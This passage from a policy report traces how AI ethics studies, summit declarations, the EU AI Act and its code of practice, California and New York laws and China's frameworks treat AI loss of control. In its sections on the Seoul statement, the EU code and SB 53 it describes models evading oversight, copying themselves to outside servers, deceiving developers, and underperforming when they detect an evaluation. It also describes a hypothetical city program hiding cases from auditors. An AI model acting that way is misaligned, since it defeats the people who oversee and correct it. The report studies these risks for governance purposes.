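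The European result is therefore the firmest, though "health and safety" is a stock phrase in product law. The comparison also mixes laws, executive orders and diplomatic initiatives, which would use different vocabulary even if one government had written them all. The study supports the point that a shared word can belong to different systems of rules, as "controllable" does in China, but it is much weaker evidence of what American officials mean by safety.

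### What the studies found about AGI and control

| Study | Collection | Nearest category | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 documents, to April 2019 | None among the eleven principles | Alignment with human values appears as one way of doing good |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 documents | "Human control of technology" | 69% of documents |
| Hagendorff | Just over 20 documents | Long-term risks | A lack of discussion |
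| Schiff and colleagues | 112 documents, to July 2019 | "AGI and existential threats" | One of the six least covered of 25 topics |
| Gornet and colleagues | 436 documents | Keywords for AGI | 7% of documents |
| Saheb | 57 government documents | None among the 19 topics | Human supervision appears under autonomy |
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 national strategies | General codes for safety | No figure for AGI or control |
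| Guo and Zhang | EU, US and Chinese texts, 2023–2025 | Words close to "safety" | Neither "control" nor "alignment" among the closest 20 |

Schiff and colleagues provide the best evidence because they decided in advance to check every document for AGI. Official documents covered about two thirds of their topics on average, so short lists alone do not explain AGI's low rank. Even the documents that raised AGI mostly called the danger uncertain or unrealistic and said it should not be a priority. Schiff and colleagues cite two examples, both official, which are the 2016 White House report and a 2018 paper from Austria's council on robotics and AI.

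The scoring measured how fully a document discussed a topic, not whether it treated the topic as a serious concern. A government document that spent a whole section explaining why AGI was no concern would get the maximum score of 2. More documents therefore discussed AGI than expressed concern about it.

None of these studies shows clearly whether governments differed from non-profits on AGI. Schiff and colleagues show each sector's scores only in a chart, and they do not include AGI among the differences they discuss between governments and non-profits. Gornet and colleagues report one figure for all issuers, although their vocabulary analysis suggests that all kinds of organisation used the term.

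Governments did not go on ignoring every subject that ranked low in 2019. Misinformation was another of the six least covered topics, but disinformation was among the main risks in the OECD's later questionnaire.

Gornet and colleagues found mentions of AGI in 7% of the documents, or about 30, and their keywords for fairness in 48%. Most of the documents that mentioned AGI also contained a fairness keyword, so AGI was not confined to specialist texts about the distant future.

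But they searched only for "AGI" and "artificial general intelligence", so a text about superintelligence or human-level AI could discuss loss of control at length without matching. The choice of keywords also made a large difference to their other results. Only 4% of the documents matched a search for "XAI", the technical abbreviation for explainable AI, and the names of two explanation tools, while 67% matched "explain" and related words. The figures for fairness range from 18% to 72%, depending on the list of words. So 7% is better read as the share of documents that mentioned AGI by name than as the share that discussed the danger.

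Fjeld and colleagues found the theme "Human control of technology" in 69% of their documents. A theme with that name could include both a patient's right to have a doctor review an automated decision and an operator's ability to shut a system down. The figure therefore shows that human oversight was a common subject, but not that drafters had considered a system that resists oversight.

### Topics without a category

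A study cannot count a topic for which it has no category. The collection that Jobin and colleagues used is a clear example, because at least seven of its 84 documents discuss very advanced AI, wrong goals or the need to keep AI under human control:

- the Asilomar principles
- Japan's draft guidelines of 2017
- the White House report of 2016
- the American research plan that accompanied it
- the European Parliament's report on robotics
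- the AI4People paper
- the EU expert group's final guidelines, in a footnote

Seven out of 84 is about 8%, and a search of the whole collection would probably find more. Yet none of the eleven principles in the published results is about control. The researchers filed "aligning AI with human values" under beneficence, as one way to promote good. They cite two documents for this, one from Dubai and one from the engineers' association IEEE, but not the Asilomar list, which has a principle on the same subject.

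Jobin and colleagues wanted to know which broad values the guidelines shared, and a warning in a few documents would not have changed the answer. But the absence of a category from their results is not evidence that the documents never raised the subject.

Faveri and Bhasin built their codebook from patterns they noticed while reading the strategies, so its lack of a code for AGI or alignment is weak evidence that neither was a prominent theme. Some strategies may still have mentioned them. Britain's 2021 promise to take non-aligned AGI seriously would have had to be filed under a general code such as "safe and responsible AI", together with promises about product testing. The researchers suggest adding AI safety frameworks to the codebook in future.

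Topic modelling has a different limitation. The software Saheb used needs a group of words to recur often enough to form a pattern. Children's online safety became its own topic, probably because some documents discussed it at length, but a single paragraph about AGI in a long national strategy would be unlikely to produce one. Gornet and colleagues acknowledge that their methods also capture common themes better than rare ones. Their example is power struggles, a theme that appeared in their documents but that the model left out because it wasn't statistically central.

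Comparing documents with a fixed text has a similar limit. *Evaluation of Document Similarity between Corporate AI Ethics Guideline and UNESCO’s AI* (Suzuki, 2023) used a language model to measure how closely the guidelines of 49 technology companies matched the ten principles in UNESCO's Recommendation. The companies had broadly similar scores and tended to neglect sustainability. But if a company added a careful section on losing control of AI, its score would not rise for any part that UNESCO had left out.

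The rules for choosing documents can remove relevant passages before anyone starts counting. Schiff and colleagues kept only the latest version of each text. That rule would replace the EU group's December 2018 draft with the final guidelines, which lack the draft's warning about loss of alignment. Gornet and colleagues excluded drafts and unofficial translations, so they could include a Chinese text on controllable AI only if it had an official English version.

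### How far "largely absent" holds

Few AI principles documents published up to the middle of 2019 discussed AGI, and most of those that did played it down. This is the strongest evidence that loss of control was largely absent from AI principles before 2023, but it doesn't support a claim that broad. The evidence for 2020 to 2022 is much thinner, because the two studies of government documents that reach into those years had no category for loss of control.

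The claim does not hold for human oversight, which was common. None of these studies counted how often official texts dealt with ordinary systems that pursue the wrong goal, so that is not yet known. A coding category for AGI and existential threats might not capture passages such as the one on goal misspecification in the 2016 American research plan.

A better count would need separate codes for AGI, for wrong goals in ordinary systems, and for systems that resist correction. It would also need to include drafts and explanatory notes, and record whether each document took each risk seriously. The 2016 White House report, for example, would count as dismissive about AGI but serious about wrong goals in ordinary systems.

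## Summit declarations from Bletchley in 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England about AI systems that might not follow human intentions. Ministers went further in Seoul in May 2024. The next summit statement, in Paris in February 2025, didn't mention the subject. A year later in New Delhi, governments endorsed a declaration that doesn't contain the words "safety", "risk" or "control".

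### What changed in early 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that passed a simulated bar exam, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the Asilomar principles, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted the principles and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. It also called for AI that was safe, transparent, robust, aligned and trustworthy. Officials knew most of those words from the OECD and EU texts, but "aligned" was new to them.

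No laboratory paused. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no argument, and its force came from its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In 2016 the White House had cited the consensus among private-sector experts as a reason not to change policy, but by mid-2023 some of the best-known people in the industry were asking governments to act.

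The British government had published its white paper on AI regulation a week after the first letter. The paper's five principles left out loss of control. In late May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of the same three companies, and on 7 June he announced a summit on AI safety. His officials planned it around two kinds of risk, misuse and loss of control.

Britain's 2021 strategy had already mentioned "non-aligned" AGI. The letters and the companies' support gave Britain a reason to use that language abroad. Sunak also wanted Britain to lead on AI after leaving the EU, so he might have held an AI summit anyway, though probably with a different agenda.

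### The wording agreed at Bletchley

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) mentions control twice. In the main passage, governments wrote that substantial risks may arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Later they encouraged developers to be open about their plans to prevent "misuse and issues of control".

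The first phrase is clumsy, but it separates control from misuse and describes the problem as a gap between what people intend and what a system does, so it passes the first section's test for wrong goals. The city office's complaints program has this fault, but it would probably fall outside the declaration's scope because the signatories were concerned with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and with some narrower systems that could cause serious harm.

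The phrase "issues of control" is also milder than the discussion around it, since it could describe a brief, easily fixed fault. Participants at the summit picked out misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. The governments accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic", but they didn't mention extinction.

The governments also kept the older vocabulary. "Human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" appears twice and "inclusive" six times. One sentence lists human rights, transparency, explainability, fairness, accountability, human oversight, bias and privacy, and the governments called all of these issues "critically important" before they turned to frontier AI. Anyone who had worked on the 2019 OECD principles would have recognised most of the page, because the governments had added the new material to that earlier list.

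China, India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration. It went further than the 2019 G20 principles, which all four had endorsed and which did not mention loss of control. Russia and South Africa did not sign, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

The declaration imposed no duties, and its practical results came from accompanying arrangements. Ministers told the UK Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, and that a new British AI Safety Institute would test models.

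Scientists may have supplied some of the ideas. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, credits unofficial talks among experts with informing the official negotiations on misuse and loss of control. One of its examples is a statement from Ditchley, an English country house where Western and Chinese researchers met shortly before the summit. Bengio, who had signed both open letters, took part in those talks. The participants seem to be the same small circle of researchers who had supplied officials with ideas about control since 2016. But the ITU doesn't identify a phrase that passed from the scientists' statement into a government text, so their influence on the wording is plausible but unconfirmed.

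### Hiroshima and Seoul

The G7 had started its own process at its Hiroshima summit in May 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, it published eleven guiding principles for organisations that develop advanced AI and a voluntary code of conduct that expands on them. The G7 presented both as building on the OECD principles.

Neither text names loss of control, but the code implies it. The G7 listed models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks developers should test for, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and bias. Testers can act on that more easily than on "issues of control". But the code doesn't explain why self-copying would be dangerous, so a reader who had never thought about AI escaping its operators might mistake it for a routine computer security problem.

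The Seoul summit produced two government texts. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration that described safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals but did not mention loss of control. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer statement, which contains the most explicit passage on this risk in any of the summit texts. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's ability or tendency to "evade human oversight", whether by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They also accepted the need to prevent "misuse or misalignment" of systems that act with little supervision.

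The OECD's override clause, adopted less than three weeks earlier, assumed that the mechanisms would work, while the ministers at Seoul recognized that a system might defeat them. The Seoul wording would cover the complaints program if it hid its unanswered cases from the auditors and ran on a sufficiently advanced model.

China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement, so the most explicit wording had narrower backing than the vaguer wording from Bletchley.

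### Paris and New Delhi

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The summit's statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of signatories, has six priorities: access, trustworthy AI, innovation, work, sustainability and international cooperation. "Safe" is one of seven adjectives in a list: "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

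In a paragraph on trust and safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their part in international cooperation and promised work on information integrity and transparency. They didn't repeat what those summits had agreed about control or mention human oversight, although it was one of the most widely used terms in the older principles.

Fifty-eight countries signed, including China, India and the Vatican, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. Of the 29 Bletchley participants, 23 signed. The six that did not sign were Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States.

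Britain and the United States had different reasons for not signing. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security. Britain therefore wanted a tougher text, at least on security. The American delegation gave no detailed reason, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

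India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration covers seven subjects, including skills, access to computing, science and energy efficiency. The section closest to Bletchley's concerns is "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments "recognize the importance of security in AI systems" and refer to voluntary measures led by industry. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never uses "alignment" or "oversight".

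The copy of the declaration from the Embassy of India, Belgrade (*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026) lists 89 endorsers, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, perhaps because some joined late. The embassy's list includes the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. It includes all 29 Bletchley participants except Nigeria and Türkiye.

Nearly all of the same countries signed both texts, so a change in signatories can't explain the change in wording. The host matters more. Britain organised its summit around frontier risks, South Korea added innovation and inclusivity, France emphasised public benefit, and India concentrated on access and development. Visiting governments can argue over sentences but have little chance of changing the subject. Governments also changed between the summits. American officials negotiated for Joe Biden's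 administration at Bletchley and for Donald Trump's at New Delhi.

### The G7 after Hiroshima

The G7 moved in the same direction. In their statement on "AI for Prosperity" (G7, 2025), the leaders promised to help governments and small firms adopt AI, and called for "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" systems. The word "risks" appears once in the statement, in a sentence about developing countries' fear of disruption and of being left out. In December 2025, the G7 digital ministers reported on tools to expand the use of AI in government (G7, 2025).

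At their meeting in Paris in May 2026, the G7 digital ministers commended the Hiroshima process's revised framework, under which companies report how they assess and reduce risks. But when the G7 leaders met at Évian the following month, none of their texts mentioned the process, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

G7 leaders did address frontier AI in their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), one of nine declarations from Évian. They asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, and a group of cyber experts to share more information because of recent advances in frontier models. These requests concern risks to banks and networks, and the statement doesn't mention AI systems that evade their operators.

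The leaders worried more about American control over access to advanced models. On 12 June, three days before the summit, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models on grounds of national security, and the company shut them down worldwide without notice. Bitter (2026) argues in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that this made the other members' dependence on the United States a leading topic of discussion. The shutdown showed countries such as Canada and Japan that the American government could quickly cut off their access to a frontier model when the developer cooperated.

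### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, by consensus on 21 March 2024 (王, 2026, *联合国大会通过首个有关人工智能的决议*). The resolution's title refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems for sustainable development, and its text adds other familiar adjectives, including human-centric, explainable and inclusive. It promotes human oversight mainly as a way to review automated decisions that affect people. That would help a resident whose complaint the city's program had wrongly closed, but only if she found out and appealed. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted a Chinese proposal on helping countries build their capacity to use AI.

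In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel. The Dialogue's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. Loss of control is not among the resolution's themes, though CFG, a Brussels think tank, noted in its submission that they include human oversight and safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

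The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called in a speech for worldwide controls on AI, particularly on chips and weapons. These were controls that states would impose on a technology, not an operator's ability to stop a system.

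The two ambassadors who chaired the meeting identified four areas of emerging agreement, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They were that AI holds promise if people weigh the opportunities against the risks; that divides in computing power, data and skills persist; that governments must protect human rights, and children in particular; and that no country or company can govern AI alone. Agreeing with all four does not require a view on whether AI systems might escape human control.

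By November, governments were finding it harder to agree even on general texts that avoided the subject of loss of control. A UN committee approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies, and the EU that it tried to influence a separate UN process before substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. None of the reported objections concerned loss of control.

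### The texts compared

In the table, "named" means the text refers directly to problems of control or to systems that evade oversight, and "implied" means it mentions a related danger. Under "alignment", the table includes only references to the goals or behaviour of AI systems, not promises to "align" governments' efforts.

| Text | Loss of control | Alignment | Human oversight | Trustworthy | Inclusive |
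| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiroshima principles and code, October 2023 | Implied | No | No | Yes | In the leaders' covering statement |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Named | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First UN resolution, March 2024 | Missing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul leaders and ministers, May 2024 | Named, by ministers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Missing | No | No | Yes | Yes |
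| G7 leaders on AI, June 2025 | Missing | No | No | Yes | No |
| UN resolution on the Dialogue and panel, August 2025 | Missing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Missing | No | No | Yes | No |
| G7 leaders on growth, June 2026 | Missing | No | No | No | No |

"Trustworthy" appears in every text except the last, which is mostly about trade and finance. It is the most durable word in the table but also one of the least demanding. The New Delhi declaration omits "inclusive", but the omission is misleading because the declaration's main theme is broad access to AI. It also omits "loss of control" and has no obvious synonym for it.

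### Did safety crowd out development and present harms?

Critics complained about the emphasis on extreme risks before the Bletchley summit opened. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to Sunak that the summit had marginalised the people and workers most affected by AI, and that AI was already causing harm. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. She asked whether it was not existential for an older man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

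The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the UN meeting that cooperation and capacity-building were the key to using AI for development (South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026)). Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, which suggests that many of them shared the South Centre's view. Most other groups put safety first. A country with few data centres and no AI developers has reason to care more about getting the technology than about restraining it.

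The declarations themselves give little support to the argument that concern about control crowded out concern about present harms. At Bletchley, governments addressed control alongside bias, privacy and the digital divide, and at Seoul ministers treated safety and inclusivity together. If concern about control had displaced present harms, those harms should have received more attention once later declarations dropped control. They did to some extent at Paris, where governments wrote about jobs, energy, gender equality and the integrity of information. They did not at New Delhi, where the declaration left out human rights, bias, privacy, transparency and accountability, all of which were in the Bletchley text.

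The critics were also talking about ministers' time, research money and places in the discussions, and the wording of a declaration can't show whether extreme risks took up too much of these. Development and control also don't have to compete, because a ministry that can't test or monitor the systems it buys has a problem with both. At the Geneva meeting, Urvashi Aneja, who founded an Indian research studio, described the lack of capacity for oversight as one of the least-discussed divides in AI, according to the ITU.

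Competition for investment explains the later texts better. India's summit closed with a $200 billion investment boost as well as a declaration, and France also used its summit to attract business. The American official who spoke in Geneva emphasised adoption and economic growth. A host courting AI companies has little to gain from a paragraph about losing control of their products. Hosts that want both the United States and China to sign also have good reason to leave out anything either might refuse. This is an inference from the hosts' interests, and none of them gave it as a reason for dropping the subject.

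Governments still addressed loss of control through the scientists they had appointed. Bengio's report has a section on it. The UN panel, which he co-chairs, warned governments in July 2026 that reliable methods of controlling AI agents were lagging behind the agents' abilities. Its co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the evidence. Like the OECD's expert group on AI futures, these bodies can write about the risk without any government having to agree to act on it.

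In the autumn of 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI, safety and security returned to the titles and agendas of official meetings. G7 digital ministers discussed "AI security" online on 20 October, and the chair issued a statement on frontier AI. According to 春夏冬's report from Japan, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (2026), one option was to set up a high-level group of specialists. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November. It opens with a commitment to advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", which combines the concerns of Bletchley and New Delhi.

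## Laws and codes that name loss of control

As summit declarations stopped mentioning loss of control, legislators and regulators were writing it into more authoritative texts. By late 2026 the EU, California and New York had adopted rules that name the risk and apply to developers of the most capable models, though New York's had not yet taken effect. A Chinese standards committee had made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, opened for signature in 2024, kept the older vocabulary.

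### From Bletchley to the EU AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. National governments and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Negotiators settled the main terms in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit.

The summit's influence is plain in recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. It contains ten consecutive words from the Bletchley Declaration, "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". It also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, which the G7 had listed in its Hiroshima code. The recital attributes these concerns to "international approaches" and names neither text.

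A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. The relevant duties are in article 55, which applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Companies that provide such models have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the products built on those models. Neither this definition nor article 55 mentions control, so without the recital a company could have argued that the law did not cover loss of control.

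The Act also keeps much of the 2019 vocabulary. Its first article promotes "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and another recital repeats the EU expert group's seven requirements. A person must be able to halt systems in high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, with a stop button or something similar. This rule, like the OECD's override clause, assumes that the stop mechanism will work.

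### What the EU code asks of developers

Article 55 is too general to specify which tests a company should run, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes including misalignment with human intent or values, self-replication, deception and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Unlike the definition in Bengio's 2026 scientific report, it doesn't require the loss to be permanent or very hard to reverse.

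Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence that they do. The drafters expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

If the model inside the city office's complaints program comes from a company that has signed, the company can't skip loss of control just because its engineers find the idea far-fetched. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that it is one of four risks developers must always assess, along with large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company has to write down scenarios for each risk. For loss of control, one could be the model copying itself to a rented server when an operator tries to replace it.

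The company then tests the model with methods that at least match the state of the art, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. The code's definition of deception covers a model that detects an evaluation and deliberately underperforms, and the drafters suggest measuring how well a model can evade oversight. The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It must also give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe.

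The company must then set thresholds, which the code calls "systemic risk tiers". These must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and they must include at least one that the model hasn't reached. One tier might be that the model can copy itself to an outside server when told to, and a higher one that it can do so without the monitoring software detecting it. The company then decides what level of risk is acceptable, leaving a margin in case a safeguard fails or the model subverts it. If the risk is too high, the company has to hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it until better safeguards reduce the risk.

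The company sends its risk framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the model contributes to a serious incident, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model moving its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage
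- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The code is far more demanding than the earlier principles, and its drafters clearly anticipated that safeguards could fail. Its main weakness is that companies set their own risk tiers, so two signatories could test equally capable models, set different thresholds and both comply.

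The first item in the code's list of dangerous model tendencies is "misalignment with human intent". This covers goal misspecification without naming it, because it includes a model whose developers gave it the wrong objective as well as one that learned a wrong objective in training. The code therefore fully passes the first section's test. Developers must also describe how they intend the model to behave, so testers can compare its behaviour with that description. But the description could be wrong, and a model that followed it exactly could still do harm.

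The complaints program shows another gap. Its fault comes from the target the city office chose, but the office has no duties under the code because it didn't make the model. The developer should consider how others will build on its model, but it is unlikely to foresee that a city would tell the program to minimise open complaints.

One of the code's chairs, Marietje Schaake, had proposed in 2016 that the European Parliament delete its recital about AI surpassing human intellect. She led the code's working group on governance, so others may have written the definition of loss of control. Her positions would also be consistent if she thought the subject belonged in rules for frontier models but not in a resolution on liability for robots.

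### A treaty in the older vocabulary

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU, adopted its convention on AI on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The treaty binds states that ratify it, so it has more legal weight than the code. Its principles are human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. This list adds little to the 2019 texts. None of the articles mentions loss of control or AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend.

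The convention's drafters must have known about the subject. The OECD had added its override clause two weeks earlier, and ministers met in Seoul the following week to discuss models that evade oversight. Within a year, Britain, the United States and the EU signed both the Bletchley Declaration, which covers control, and the convention, which leaves it out.

The convention's purpose probably explains the difference. It commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI, and to assess risks to all three. A system that escaped its operators' control could damage any of the three, but negotiators working from human rights law would think first of discrimination, surveillance and the right to challenge a decision. Negotiations also began in 2022, before governments paid much attention to loss of control.

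### California's law and New York's copy

In 2018 California's legislators endorsed the Asilomar principles, including those on self-improving AI, without imposing any duties. Seven years later they passed *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which includes penalties, and the governor signed it on 29 September. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

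The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks, including the risk that a model they use internally bypasses oversight.

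Legislators also used the term "loss of control" in two places, without defining it in either. They listed it in their findings with hacking and biological attacks among the dangers of advanced AI, and they included loss of control that causes death or bodily injury among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report to the state. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law thus covers models that resist correction, but it is narrower than the Asilomar resolution and doesn't address the wrong goals that might lead models to resist.

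According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendment replaced much of the act's text with text from California's law.

The California and New York definitions of a critical safety incident differ by a single added "or". Their overlap in three-word sequences is about 94%, compared with 17% for NATO and the Pentagon. In its findings, New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats 25 words of California's sentence on catastrophic risks but omits the next part, which names loss of control. The omission has little effect because the act's list of incidents still includes the term.

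New York kept a stricter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report an incident compared with California's 15 days. Both states require a report within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But New York gave up its broader definition of a safety incident, which was more important. Its original text covered events that provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including through autonomous behaviour, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. A developer might have had to report a model that broke out of its test environment without hurting anyone, whereas under California's wording loss of control generally counts only after someone has died or been injured.

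A practical reason for the copying is that the same few companies have to comply in both states and would rather not prepare two frameworks. A JD Supra article predicts that they will design their reporting around New York's shorter deadline, as carmakers once built cars to meet California's emission limits.

In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes a system that subverts shutdown mechanisms or one that pursues goals other than those its designers or operators intended. The second case is very close to goal misspecification and would cover the complaints program's behaviour more directly than either state law, but only if the program ran on a model advanced enough to fall under the bill.

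Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, group the bill with California's law and the EU code as legal frameworks that address loss of control. Unlike the other two, the bill was only a proposal. Apollo Research also warns that policymakers have no shared understanding of what "loss of control" means in practice. The differences between these American texts support that warning.

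### China's yearly frameworks

China has included loss of control in official guidance, which it has updated every September since 2024. The guidance comes from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. In the first version, the committee treated AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control as an extreme scenario, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

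Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 15 September 2025, made preventing loss of control a principle. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes its warning that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, "creating risks of vying with humanity for control". An appendix calls for AI whose values match those of people, and for human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. The framework also recommends circuit breakers and a one-click control for extreme situations.

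The framework has no binding force, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) predicts that officials will turn it into standards and rules faster than the United States would. TC260's actions give this prediction some support. It published a draft plan of technical standards four months after the first version, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading AI risks. Many companies and laboratories, including Alibaba and Huawei, worked on version 2.0, so some developers that would have to apply such standards already know the text.

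Sheehan and Singer add that the Communist Party fears AI escaping human control "and therefore the party's". "Controllable" had the same double meaning in earlier Chinese texts. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of AI loss of control in Chinese writing. It describes two sides of the idea: a machine no longer follows its rules or people's wishes, and people can no longer manage it.

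In 2025, TC260 wrote that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence could not be ruled out in future. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026) goes further. The preface describes AI's recursive self-improvement as a trend that has already appeared, and says people should watch whether the speed and direction of development exceed their control. The EU expert group cut its own warning on this subject in 2019. Version 3.0 also adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents.

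President Xi Jinping used similar language in Shanghai in July 2026, calling on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of such statements, presents them as evidence that China is willing to cooperate. MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and chose the quotations to support that campaign, so the standards work is better evidence of what Chinese officials intend to do at home.

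### The definitions side by side

| Text | Status | Wording on loss of control | Wrong goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code, 2025 | Voluntary means of complying with a binding law | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes, as misalignment with human intent |
| California, 2025 | Binding | A model evades its developer or user; reportable if it causes death or injury | No |
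| New York, amended 2026 | Binding from January 2027 | As in California | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Proposal | A list of behaviours, including subverting shutdown | Yes, as goals that differ from those intended |
| China's Framework 2.0, 2025 | Official guidance | AI competes with humanity for control | In part, as value alignment |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Binding on states that ratify it | None | No |

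The EU's definition depends on what people can no longer do, while California's depends on what the model does and whether anyone is hurt. An incident could therefore count as loss of control under the EU's definition but not under California's.

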